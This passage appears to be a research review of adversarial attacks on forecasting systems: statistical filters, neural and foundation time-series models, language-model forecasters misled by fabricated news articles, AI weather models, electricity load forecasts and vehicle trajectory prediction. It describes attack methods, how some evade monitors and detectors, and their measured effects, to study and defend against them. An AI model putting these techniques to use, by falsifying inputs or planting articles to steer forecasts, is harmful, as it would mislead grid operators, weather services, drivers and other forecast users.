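A greedy attack, which always reported the most extreme values allowed, could also hide the red lights in the first scenario. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, it used about 30 times the effort of the planned attack. It also changed the warning light in 23 of the 25 preparatory steps, while the planned attack changed it in none.

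Ma and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it is designed to keep the lights normal until the target moment, but it required large changes to the data. In tests that limited the size of each change, the attack needed a limit of 18 (metres for distance, metres per second for speed) to hide all ten red lights, and it hid none with a limit of 14. The radar kept measuring the true speed throughout, but the simulated system did not compare the two instruments.

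### Decisions and uncertainty as targets

The adversary in the car simulation wanted a particular light and would accept any estimate that produced it. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* applies this idea to forecasting in general. Its adversary wants the forecaster to make a bad decision and has no target forecast.

In one example, a company must decide whether to place an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per viewer, so it is profitable only if the page gets more than about 105 visits. The model forecasts about 80. An insider adds a small number of false visits over the preceding 20 periods, which raises the forecast above 105 and changes the best decision under the model from no to yes.

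In another example, a supermarket should have stocked 136 units of a product for the weekend. The adversary could falsify three weeks of sales figures and wanted the order to be 116 or less, a cut of 15 percent (the paper describes it as 20 percent). The supermarket had a monitor that checked how well its model had predicted recent sales. An attack that changed the figures as little as possible reduced the order to 116 but would have triggered the monitor. Another attack, which made the figures for the previous three weekends decline gradually, produced the same order and would not have triggered it.

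These problems are no longer convex, so the paper uses simulated annealing to look for a good attack. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a local optimum. This method finds attacks that work but can't guarantee that they are the best.

An adversary may also want to change how certain a forecast appears. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) show how to falsify inputs so that the whole predicted distribution, including its width, moves towards one the adversary has chosen. In their regression models, the width depends on the inputs.

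In the standard Kalman filter, a false reading can shift the centre of the forecast but not the stated margin of error, because the filter computes its error variances without using the readings. The forecaster will therefore be just as confident in the shifted forecast as in one based on unaltered readings.

### Adversaries who are unsure of the model

Most of these attacks assume that the adversary knows the forecaster's model exactly. A Bayesian adversary instead assigns probabilities to the possible models and chooses the attack with the lowest expected loss.

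Suppose the river hacker thinks the forecaster's weight is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The average is the correct 0.8, but the expected squared miss after a false reading of o degrees is

(0.8o − 4)² + 0.04o²

where 0.04 is the variance of the hacker's guess. This has the same effect as raising the price of a false reading from 0.36 to 0.40. The best false reading falls from 3.2 to 3.08, and the expected daily cost rises from 5.76 to 6.15. Uncertainty makes an adversary with a target more cautious, even when the beliefs are right on average.

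*Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues, 2024) considers an adversary who only wants disruption and tries to move the forecaster's conclusions as far as possible while keeping the data plausible. This adversary maximises a squared distance instead of minimising it, and there may be several local maxima. The problem is therefore often non-convex, even for a linear model that the adversary knows perfectly.

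In one test, a lender estimated the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the borrower, and the adversary could change each fact by up to 10 percent. With unaltered facts, the estimate was 12.7 percent. An adversary who knew the model lowered it to 12.1 percent. One who was uncertain about the model, but whose beliefs about it were right on average, lowered it only to 12.5 percent.

One test used house prices and measured disruption with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The fully informed attack scored 255, and attacks based on four other sets of beliefs scored between 38 and 310. A score can exceed 255 because the informed attacker gave up some disruption to keep the data plausible, and an attacker with wrong beliefs may misjudge what looks plausible.

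Caballero and colleagues suggest that keeping a model's parameters secret may be a defence. This protection is weak for a simple AR forecaster if an adversary can infer its weights from its published forecasts. It may be more effective when the adversary sees only the decisions based on the forecasts.

*Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) adds the possibility that an attempt to falsify a reading fails. A hidden Markov model is similar to the river equations, but the state and the readings each take one of a few fixed values. In the paper's small example, the state has three possible values, each reading has six, and the record contains five readings. The adversary wants the forecaster to believe that the process was in a certain state at the third step.

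When the adversary knew the model fairly well and each falsification had a 95 percent chance of success, changing one well-chosen reading could raise the forecaster's probability for that state from almost 0 to 0.8. When the adversary knew less about the model and the chance of success was 75 percent, the results were generally worse for the adversary and less predictable. Changing more readings increased the typical effect but also made it more variable. Most attacks that changed only one or two readings achieved little.

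The adversary therefore has to find the few good attacks among many poor ones. Because the readings can take only fixed values, the adversary can't search by adjusting them gradually. Five readings with six possible values each allow 7,776 records, and checking them all took 30 to 55 minutes on a computing cluster. The larger problems in the same study have up to 30 readings with 30 possible values each, or about 2 × 10⁴⁴ records, and for those the adversary has to use an approximate search.

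## False inputs to neural and language-model forecasters

For an AR forecaster, a table of fixed numbers gives the effect of each false reading on each forecast, so an adversary can find the best falsification with a single calculation. A neural network has no such table, because the effect of one false reading depends on the other readings. But most networks behave almost linearly close to the current readings. An adversary who knows the network can compute its slopes, meaning how much the forecast changes per unit change in each reading. An attack that uses these slopes to choose the false readings is called a gradient attack.

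### From images to readings

Gradient attacks began as a way to fool programs that recognise images. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) trace their development in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. The fast gradient sign method, from the mid-2010s, computes the slope of the program's error with respect to each pixel's value, then raises or lowers every value by the same small amount ε, depending on the slope's sign. Later methods take many smaller steps, recompute the slopes after each one, and cut back any total change that exceeds ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this from a random starting point.

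For a forecaster, the readings replace the pixels and the squared forecast error replaces the recognition error. In the AR example with weights 0.5 and −0.6, Monday's 1 and Tuesday's 2 gave a forecast of 0.4 for Wednesday. If the adversary wants a higher forecast and can change each reading by at most 0.1, the sign method raises Tuesday to 2.1 and lowers Monday to 0.9, which makes the forecast 0.51. Because this model is linear, no other change within the limit raises the forecast more. In a neural network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so extra steps usually help, but the search can still stop at a falsification that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

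Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write steering and plain degradation as one problem. The adversary chooses the perturbation δ that maximises

σ × loss(forecast from x + δ, reference)

within the size limit. With σ = −1, the attack pulls the forecast towards the reference, which is a target such as the original forecast turned upside down or with a steady drift added. With σ = +1, it pushes the forecast away from the reference.

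An adversary who wants the largest error would like to use the true outcome as the reference, but it hasn't happened yet. The usual substitute is the model's own forecast from unaltered readings, as in the repulsive attack described earlier. Before the attack, the forecast equals the reference, so the loss and all its slopes are zero and the sign method changes nothing. Starting from a random change to the readings, as in PGD, avoids this problem.

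According to Su and colleagues, Mode and Hoque applied the sign method and its multi-step version to three kinds of neural forecaster in 2020, and Heinrich and others later used PGD on wind power forecasts. These early studies showed that attack methods developed for images also work on forecasters. They tested fairly small networks trained for one task and attacked each input separately, as if it were an image.

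### Forecasts with a stated uncertainty

A probabilistic forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. Unlike the standard Kalman filter, many neural forecasters compute the spread of this range from the readings, so a false reading can change both its centre and its spread.

Suppose a grid operator expects demand of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and holds enough capacity to meet demand in 95 percent of cases, or about 116. An attack that halves the forecast standard deviation lowers this capacity to about 108 but leaves the central forecast at 100, so anyone who checks only the central forecast will see nothing wrong.

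Many of these networks produce the range by simulation. They draw a random value for the first step, feed it back in, draw the next, and repeat the process to obtain hundreds of possible futures. An adversary can hold the random draws fixed, compute the slopes for each simulated future, and average them. *INTARG* notes that Dang-Nhu and others attacked forecasters of this type in 2020 to make them over- or underestimate.

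### One reading in many windows

If a forecaster uses the last 96 hours of readings and makes a new forecast every hour, each reading appears in up to 96 successive windows. The methods borrowed from image recognition attack each window separately, so they usually give the same reading a different false value in each. Nobody can do this by tampering with a meter, because the meter reports each hour only once. Someone who intercepts every request to the forecaster could do it, but they would have to keep changing the values for past hours, and Su and colleagues point out that this is easy to detect.

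The temporal unification constraint requires a reading to have the same false value in every window that includes it. A second constraint limits the change to a fixed percentage of the true reading.

Two overlapping windows of three readings illustrate how the constraint limits the adversary. The first window holds readings 1 to 3 and the second holds readings 2 to 4. Suppose each forecast is 0.6 times the newest reading in its window, minus 0.4 times the middle one, plus 0.3 times the oldest. The adversary can change any reading by up to one unit and wants both forecasts to be as high as possible.

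| Reading | Best change for the first forecast | Best change for the second forecast | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | not in the window | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | not in the window | +1 | +1 |

If the adversary could falsify each window separately, both forecasts would rise by 1.3, or 2.6 in total. But the changes to readings 2 and 3 that raise one forecast lower the other. Reading 2 has a slope of −0.4 in the first window and 0.3 in the second. These sum to −0.1, so the adversary does best to lower reading 2. Reading 3 has slopes of 0.6 and −0.4, which sum to 0.2, so the adversary raises it. The first forecast still rises by 1.3, but the second falls by 0.1. The total rise is 1.2, less than half the 2.6 possible if each window could be falsified separately.

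Su and colleagues' attack does the same with a neural network. In each round, it computes the slopes for every window, adds up those for the same reading, and moves that reading one step in the direction of the total. It also keeps some of the direction from earlier rounds, which helps it avoid getting stuck at poor local solutions.

They tested it on four neural forecasters (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer) that predict 96 steps from the previous 96. The adversary knew the model and could change each reading by up to 10 percent. The table gives the rise in mean squared error.

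| Data | Average of four models | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | iTransformer, 8.1% | TimesNet, 13.8% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | SegRNN, 14.8% | iTransformer, 55.6% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | SegRNN, 4.0% | TimesNet, 15.5% |

Squaring makes these effects look larger than they are. A 25.7 percent rise in squared error means the typical error grows by about 12 percent. When the adversary prepared the attack on one model and used it on another, the average rises were only 6.5, 8.0 and 2.1 percent.

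Attacks did much more damage without the constraint. For TimesNet on the traffic data, the strongest window-by-window attack raised the mean squared error by 105 percent, and the sign method raised it by 86 percent. With the constraint, the increase was only 15.5 percent, about a seventh of the larger figure. This comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that error figures from window-by-window attacks are a poor guide to what someone could do to a live data stream.

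Even the constrained attack requires future data that an adversary wouldn't have when falsifying a reading. Its loss uses the true future values, and the sum of slopes for each reading includes windows that aren't complete until days later.

### Attacks in real time

The adversary in *INTARG* sees only a short buffer of recent data but knows the forecaster, a neural network that predicts electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute readings. A second procedure gives each forecast a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a chosen probability. The adversary uses the sign method or a multi-step version of it, and attacks only when the current interval is among the widest tenth or so of recent ones.

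The paper describes these as moments when the model is confident, but a wide interval normally means that it is uncertain. In practice, the rule selects moments that are hard to forecast, many of them peaks in demand.

The tests used about two million readings from one household and data from 25 houses around Austin, Texas. *INTARG* reports errors up to 2.17 times as high for the household, and 2.42 times as high for the Austin houses, as those under an existing attack that ignores uncertainty. For the household, with data scaled from 0 to 1, the root mean squared error under a multi-step attack was 0.280, compared with 0.129 for the existing attack. A detector of adversarial inputs also performed worse against the selective attack, with its F1 score falling from 0.434 to 0.248, where 1 is perfect detection.

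Some of the extra error may not come from the falsified inputs. The paper measures error only at the attacked moments, when forecasts would have been poor even without the attack. Raising the size limit from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the selective attack's error only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the older attack's error rose from 0.129 to 0.287. The selective attack's small increase would be expected if much of the 0.280 error was there before the attack, but the attack may also have been close to its full effect at the smaller limit.

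*INTARG* does not require waiting for the whole series, but it may not satisfy the unification constraint. If it perturbs a whole window and leaves the next input clean, the readings that both windows share will be false in the first window and true in the second, one minute later.

### Large pretrained models

TimeGPT and TimesFM are time-series foundation models, and TimeLLM adapts an existing language model to numerical data. How much an attacker knows about a model depends on how the forecaster runs it. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers reach TimeGPT only through a paid online service, so an attacker can only send it inputs and read its forecasts. Anyone can download an open model and compute its gradients. The paper adds that inputs in energy forecasting often come from smart meters, solar inverters and outside data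 feeds that the forecaster doesn't fully control.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, designed an attack that uses only queries to the model. The adversary sends the true readings, then sends them again with a small random signal added, and checks whether the second forecast is closer to a target. The target is random noise with the same mean and spread as the input, so a successful attack would destroy any pattern in the forecast. The adversary uses this comparison to decide whether to raise or lower each reading, always by 2 percent of the dataset's average.

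One such comparison shows only whether the random signal as a whole helped, not which readings were responsible. This may partly explain why the results vary so much. On exchange rates, the attack raised TimeGPT's mean squared error from 0.256 to 0.578, while random noise of the same size raised it to 0.329. On traffic in Istanbul, the attack raised the error only from 1.890 to 1.918. With GPT-4 as the forecaster, the attack raised the error on the same traffic data from 0.805 to 1.417, while random noise raised it to 0.883. Newer models have long since replaced both TimeGPT and GPT-4.

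In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested six foundation models on eight datasets with a white-box attack (PGD) and a query-only attack that tries one pattern of changes at a time and keeps those that help the attack. The table shows the added error as a multiple of the error on clean data, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range runs from the least to the most affected dataset.

| Model | White-box attack | Query-only attack |
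|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |

TimesFM is an outlier among the four models with white-box results. The errors of the other three never rose much above 2.6 times their clean values, and TimesFM was far less affected when the adversary had no access to its gradients. The query-only attack harmed TimeMoE more than the gradient attack did on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the way TimeMoE routes inputs to different parts of the network disrupts its gradients. A model may therefore withstand a gradient attack only because its gradients are uninformative.

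The latest readings were the most vulnerable, as in the AR models. A longer history made clean forecasts more accurate but gave the adversary more readings to falsify. When the adversary could change half of the readings, extending the input from 128 readings to 512 raised the error under attack more than sevenfold. Targets that changed the whole forecast, such as its scale, were easier to reach than targets that changed only a few steps.

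Both studies attack each window separately, and the figures in the table are averages that include attacks on every reading in the window. If the unification constraint reduced the damage to these models as much as it did for TimesNet, the figures for a live data stream would be far lower.

### Planted news

Some language models search for news articles and use them to forecast events, such as an election result or a company's failure. The articles are the readings, so publishing a fabricated article is an observation attack. The adversary needs only a place to publish, not slopes or queries. Every forecaster that finds the article gets the same text, so the attack automatically satisfies the unification constraint.

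Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fabricated articles to a private copy of 17.4 million real ones and asked three forecasters 500 questions whose answers were already known. The forecasters used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each searched for articles, kept the most relevant, and took the median of five forecasts. In the main test, where the false articles argued for "yes", 56 percent of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 rose above it after one false article was added, and 89 percent did after ten were added.

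Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Asking the same forecaster again with no false articles flipped 12 percent of its answers, and adding five balanced articles flipped about 30 percent of its "no" forecasts to "yes". Five articles arguing against the forecaster's original prediction flipped 69 to 73 percent of forecasts in the two versions tested, 46 to 50 percentage points more than the balanced articles did.

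Lu and Zhang also measured the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). For the best of the three forecasters, five opposing articles worsened the score from 0.184 to 0.372. Even without false articles, this forecaster did worse than giving every question a probability of 0.15, which would have scored 0.127 because only 15 percent of the questions had the answer "yes". When all the false articles argued for "no", the score improved slightly, to 0.177, because "no" was usually right.

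The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles shifted the forecasts by 0.21 whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site. Selecting articles more strictly made the forecasts worse, because it removed genuine articles faster than false ones. The model rated the false articles as more relevant because they had been written for the question.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about share prices and from prediction markets. Putting one fabricated article among the five passages that a model read reversed 82 percent of the opposing forecasts about shares and 74 percent of those on prediction-market questions. Repeating the share forecasts without the article reversed 17 percent. Forecasts about politics reversed most often (88 percent)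 and those about sport least often (51 percent).

The article can affect a forecast only if the system finds it. A system that searched once found it in 17 percent of runs on share questions. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. These systems use eight or ten agents that search independently, and they found the article in about 90 percent of runs. The AIA version reversed 33 percent of opposing forecasts, the same percentage as the single-search system, but the article caused most of its reversals, while most of those in the single-search system were random variation. A more thorough search helps a forecaster find genuine evidence, but also makes it more likely to find false articles that an adversary has published.

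The forecasters' average accuracy in predicting the direction of share prices hardly changed, from 48 percent without the article to 52 percent with it. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way. The adversary wrote the articles without knowing the outcome and was right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out. A user who checked only long-run accuracy would not notice that the adversary was choosing the forecasts.

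Given two false articles arguing in opposite directions, the models favored one direction, although Zhang and Stadie had expected them to become cautious. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68 percent before the attack to 31 percent with the two articles. The models' written reasoning mentioned the conflict 83 percent of the time but never hedged on the direction.

A language model's reasoning usually reveals which article changed its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested this by inserting one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2 percent of cases, adopted it without mentioning it in 2.5 percent, and considered the article but rejected it in 14.7 percent.

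### Perturbations that a real change could also produce

All of these tests involved observation attacks, but a real change in the process could have produced some of the same readings.

No real change can produce the window-by-window perturbations, because the river has only one temperature at noon on Monday, whichever forecast uses it. A unified perturbation avoids this problem, but the process must also be able to move in the required way. To keep the river one degree warmer for five days, a factory has to add 1 degree on the first day and 0.2 degrees on each day after. To make the river one degree warmer and one degree cooler on alternate days, it needs pushes of 1, −1.8, 1.8, −1.8 and 1.8 degrees, and the sum of their squares is twelve times as large. Su and colleagues found that their perturbations were smoother than those of older methods, which makes a real cause more plausible. However,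 their limit lets each variable move independently, whereas real traffic that leaves one road usually turns up on another.

Whether a household could produce *INTARG*'s perturbations depends on which readings those perturbations change. Switching on a kettle raises the current minute's consumption, but the household cannot change earlier readings.

The fabricated articles are the hardest to rule out, because Zhang and Stadie's articles all describe events that could have happened. When they showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models labeled 98 percent of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time, but a forecaster doesn't normally know how many of its articles are false. Ignoring surprising news can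 also make forecasts worse when the news is true. In one of Lu and Zhang's examples, false reports about the cryptocurrency company Tether, including one of a bankruptcy filing, raised the forecast probability of its insolvency from 0.15 to 0.95. If the company really had filed for bankruptcy, 0.95 would have been a reasonable forecast.

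## Weather, electricity demand and vehicle paths

Few adversaries can choose freely between changing a process and falsifying its readings. Nobody can steer a hurricane, but an attacker could try to falsify the data that forecasts use from about a hundred satellites and many other instruments. Any driver can change their car's path, but falsifying what another vehicle's sensors record about it takes much more skill. Electricity demand is open to both attacks.

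### How observations become a starting state

A weather model starts from a value for every variable at every point of a global grid. Instruments are rarely located at the grid points, and many measure something other than the model's variables, such as the radiation that reaches a satellite. Data assimilation turns their readings into a starting state by using them to correct a short forecast made from the previous starting state. These are the same two steps as in the Kalman filter, prediction and correction, but with millions of quantities instead of one.

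The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading global weather forecasting systems. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes a function H that converts the model's state into the reading each instrument should show. The actual reading minus this expected reading is the innovation, which meteorologists call the first-guess departure. Each reading also has an expected error, which helps determine how far the reading can move the forecast's starting state.

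Weather services run several checks on a reading before they use it. ECMWF drops sources on a blocklist, compares the other readings with the short forecast, and thins out redundant ones. HIRLAM, a group of European weather services that developed a regional model, uses flags for "probably correct", "probably incorrect" and "incorrect" at the comparison stage. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) recommends caution, because a wrong observation that gets through can create weather features that don't exist.

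The assimilation then gives less weight to any remaining outliers. Under the Huber norm, for example, a reading's pull on the starting state stops growing once its departure passes a threshold. The robust filter for the river capped the influence of false, surprising readings in much the same way, and both methods have the drawback of also limiting surprising readings that are true.

ECMWF also watches whole groups of instruments. Since 2008 an automatic system has warned staff when the quality or supply of satellite data changes suddenly, according to *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (2014). The centre later extended the system to instruments on the ground, at sea and in the air. It also looks for blocklisted instruments that have improved for long enough to be worth using again.

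These methods work best against faults and isolated jumps, like the one in Paris. Small changes at many points are harder to catch if they are consistent with one another, because each change looks normal and neighbouring readings appear to support it.

### Fabricated and hidden extremes

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested small changes of this kind on GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and produces the next one by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in 40 steps. It then feeds the result back in to forecast further ahead. Calculating slopes through all 40 steps would take too much computing power, so the attack approximates them using two steps.

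The adversary knew the model completely, a fair assumption because developers have published most leading AI weather models. The adversary could add a little noise to GenCast's starting states, but the noise had to average zero over the globe for each variable. It could therefore raise the temperature in one region only if it lowered the temperature elsewhere.

Imgrund and colleagues picked 100 random places from the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the data two days ahead to try to produce a false extreme of wind, heat or rain, defined as a departure from normal that is exceeded in only about one year in a hundred. The table gives the averages.

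| Variable | Increase in noise needed for a false extreme | Change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 millimetres |

The forecast wind of 30.7 metres per second is close to the peak winds of a weak hurricane, although the actual weather had not changed. Places far from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but the average there was still below the limit.

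The attack could also hide real extremes. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data two and a half days before the peak of three historical events. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and faded, so none fell in the target region. The altered forecast for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Both forecasts would have been believable. But the one for the European heat wave of 2006 predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which any meteorologist would have questioned.

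### The size of the changes

In the experiments, the adversary changed values all over the globe by small amounts. The paper's percentages describe the added noise relative to the background error, which is the usual gap between a short forecast and the starting state that assimilation later produces. According to the paper's abstract, however, the attack changes less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite, which suggests that the adversary altered only a few readings.

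To see whether a defender would notice the attacks, Imgrund and colleagues assumed ideal conditions, in which the natural noise was constant and its level known exactly. They used a chi-square test to check whether the data varied more than this noise would explain. For attacks just strong enough to fabricate an extreme, the test had a 3.1 percent chance of detecting the wind attacks, 3.0 percent for temperature and 0.2 percent for rain. Two older attack methods had to add much more noise, and the test had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting them, except for one method's temperature attacks (46 percent).

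These detection rates also help show what the noise percentages mean. A starting state has more than 5 million values, and the measured variance of that many independent noise values typically differs from the true variance by about 0.06 percent. False noise only 0.08 percent as large as the natural noise would raise the variance by less than a millionth, and the test would have almost no chance of detecting it. But if the total noise rose by 0.08 percent, the variance would rise by 0.16 percent, two or three times the typical error.

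The published rates fit this second reading far better. The variances of independent noises add, so raising the total noise by 0.08 percent requires false noise about 4 percent as large as the natural noise, which is still small but fifty times larger than 0.08 percent.

The chi-square test also doesn't account for patterns in the noise. The attack can violate the physical links between wind, pressure and temperature, so a test for physical consistency might do better. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that ordinary measurement errors also break those links, and that extreme weather is unusual by definition.

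The study leaves a larger gap in the evidence because its adversary changed the starting state directly, after assimilation. Someone who controlled a satellite could change only its readings, which assimilation would blend with other data. If the satellite had a weight of one percent at a grid point, a false reading of one degree would move the starting temperature there by a hundredth of a degree. The study didn't test whether readings altered enough to produce the required pattern would pass ECMWF's checks. Imgrund and colleagues consider their limit conservative, because about 100 satellites feed the system and an average one would account for about one percent of the observation error.

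The adversary would also have to keep up the attack, because weather centres issue new forecasts all the time and a false storm that vanished from the next one would worry few people. But each starting state is computed partly from the previous one, as in the river's Kalman filter, so earlier falsifications might help later ones.

If the model were secret, the attack would be much harder. An attack that relies on a model's outputs may need at least 1,000 queries, which would take 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. But developers are also building systems that forecast directly from raw observations. Imgrund and colleagues expect that such systems would let an adversary compute the effect of each reading without working through a separate assimilation step.

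One paper recommends delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. Checking predicted extremes against a traditional physics-based model would help only partly, because an attack that hides a storm leaves no predicted extreme to check.

### Other attacks on weather models

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an older AI model that tracks 20 variables. Their adversary also knew the model and altered its starting state, aiming to make the next day's forecast look like the weather four days later. The attack worked when the adversary could change the whole starting state, and it still worked fairly well when they could change only the surface temperature.

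When the adversary could change only temperatures over South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change.

They also stress that their changes are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. In total they are, with the global temperature attack 56.5 percent as large as the random noise and the South American attack 10.5 percent. However, the random noise covered all 20 variables everywhere, while the attacks changed only one variable, and the South American attack changed it on only about 6 percent of the grid. At the points they changed, the typical change was about 2.5 times as large as the random noise for the global attack and twice as large for the South American one. FourCastNet may well be more sensitive to a designed pattern than to noise,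 but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) also targets particular places. It splits the weather data into components that vary quickly or slowly in space and time, and limits how much each can change, which keeps the false inputs close to the originals.

Small differences also grow in the real atmosphere, so part of the sensitivity in these tests may be genuine. Imgrund and colleagues do not report running their altered starting states through a physics-based model, which would have helped to separate the atmosphere's sensitivity from GenCast's. Froelich and Engelke (2026) provide some evidence in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, where they attacked the GraphCast model to create artificial cyclones for research. They could control a cyclone's track, but the temperature, pressure and wind fields around it lacked realistic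 gradients. A forecaster who looked at the whole map, and not just the predicted track, might therefore notice something wrong.

This could change as the methods improve. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast itself to generate the changes, so that the altered inputs look like physically plausible weather.

On how easily an outsider could get at the data, Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images. That attack interrupted the data, which people notice at once, so it isn't evidence that anyone has altered satellite data on this scale undetected.

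### False temperatures and real appliances

Electricity demand (or "load") depends on the weather, so forecasters use temperature as an input. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) tested three forecasting models, now several years old, against a hypothetical adversary who could falsify the temperatures by up to 1 or 5 degrees Fahrenheit (0.6 or 2.8 °C) but could not change the demand figures.

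In one test, the adversary tried to raise a neural network's forecasts for 150 hours and then lower them for another 150. The attack moved the forecasts in the intended direction both times. The adversary didn't need to know the network's internals, because it could either fit a copy of the network or estimate the network's gradients from its outputs. A companion study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), found that estimated gradients worked about as well as exact ones.

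At the worst hours in the companion study, temperature changes of at most 1 °F moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts. With a limit of 5 °F, errors for Switzerland exceeded 1,200 megawatts. These effects are large, given that Swiss demand averages roughly 7,000 megawatts and the altered temperature curves still looked similar to the true ones.

Attacks that lowered the forecast usually increased the percentage error more than attacks that raised the forecast. A low forecast is often the more dangerous mistake for a grid operator, because too few power stations may be ready.

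*Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) considers a state attack on electricity demand in which an adversary hijacks many internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switches them on or off together. This changes the flow of power through the transmission lines and can overload them. The adversary doesn't need access to the grid operator's computers.

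Such an attack would need a lot of devices. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that an air conditioner draws 2 kilowatts and notes that Mirai, a well-known botnet, controlled up to 600,000 devices of various kinds. At 2 kilowatts each, it takes 250,000 air conditioners to change demand by 500 megawatts and 600,000 to change it by 1,200 megawatts. To match the largest errors in the Swiss test by changing real demand, an adversary would therefore need a botnet as big as Mirai made up entirely of air conditioners, all available to switch at that moment.

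These studies examine the grid and do not test a forecaster, but the effect on a forecast follows from the same arithmetic as for the river. Suppose an operator expects demand of 7,000 megawatts at six o'clock. If false temperatures raise the forecast to 7,500, demand is still 7,000, and the operator has paid for 500 megawatts it does not need. If a botnet instead switches on 250,000 air conditioners at six, the forecast stays at 7,000 but demand rises to 7,500, and the grid is immediately short of power.

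More accurate meters would not have helped, as with any push that arrives after the forecast. The next forecast may be too high if the adversary turns the appliances off again, as when the paper mill turned off its heaters. Switching air conditioners off can have the opposite after-effect, since they may run longer later to cool the rooms.

The adversary's main task is building the botnet. In *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024), the adversary tries to destabilise the grid with as little effort as possible spent on spreading the malware. The owners of the infected devices pay for the electricity, so the adversary, unlike the paper mill, doesn't have to.

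### Misleading drivers and deceived sensors

A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds, largely from their recent positions, and plans its own path around them.

In a state attack, the adversary drives a real car along a path chosen to mislead another vehicle's prediction, and that vehicle's sensors record the path correctly. An early analysis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), found that prediction models were generally vulnerable to small changes in a path and that the resulting errors could make a self-driving car brake hard.

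The altered path must be one that a car can drive. Suppose the adversary wants a car's position to be half a metre ahead of normal, then half a metre behind, then half a metre ahead again, at half-second intervals. This is easy to write into a data file, but a real car would need to accelerate at about 8 metres per second squared, roughly as hard as emergency braking, and then brake just as hard. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) therefore built a model of a car's motion into the attack, so that it produced realistic paths.

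Even so, the attack increased the usual measures of prediction error by more than 50 percent, and measures that give more weight to errors that matter for planning by more than 37 percent. In simulations, the attack could make the self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle.

A driver has an advantage over the factory on the river because the driver decides where the car goes next, whereas the river's later temperature follows from its physics. The driver can move as if to change lanes, wait for the other vehicle to predict a lane change, and then stay in the lane. No choice of gain can prevent this, because the driver makes the final decision after the other vehicle has made its forecast.

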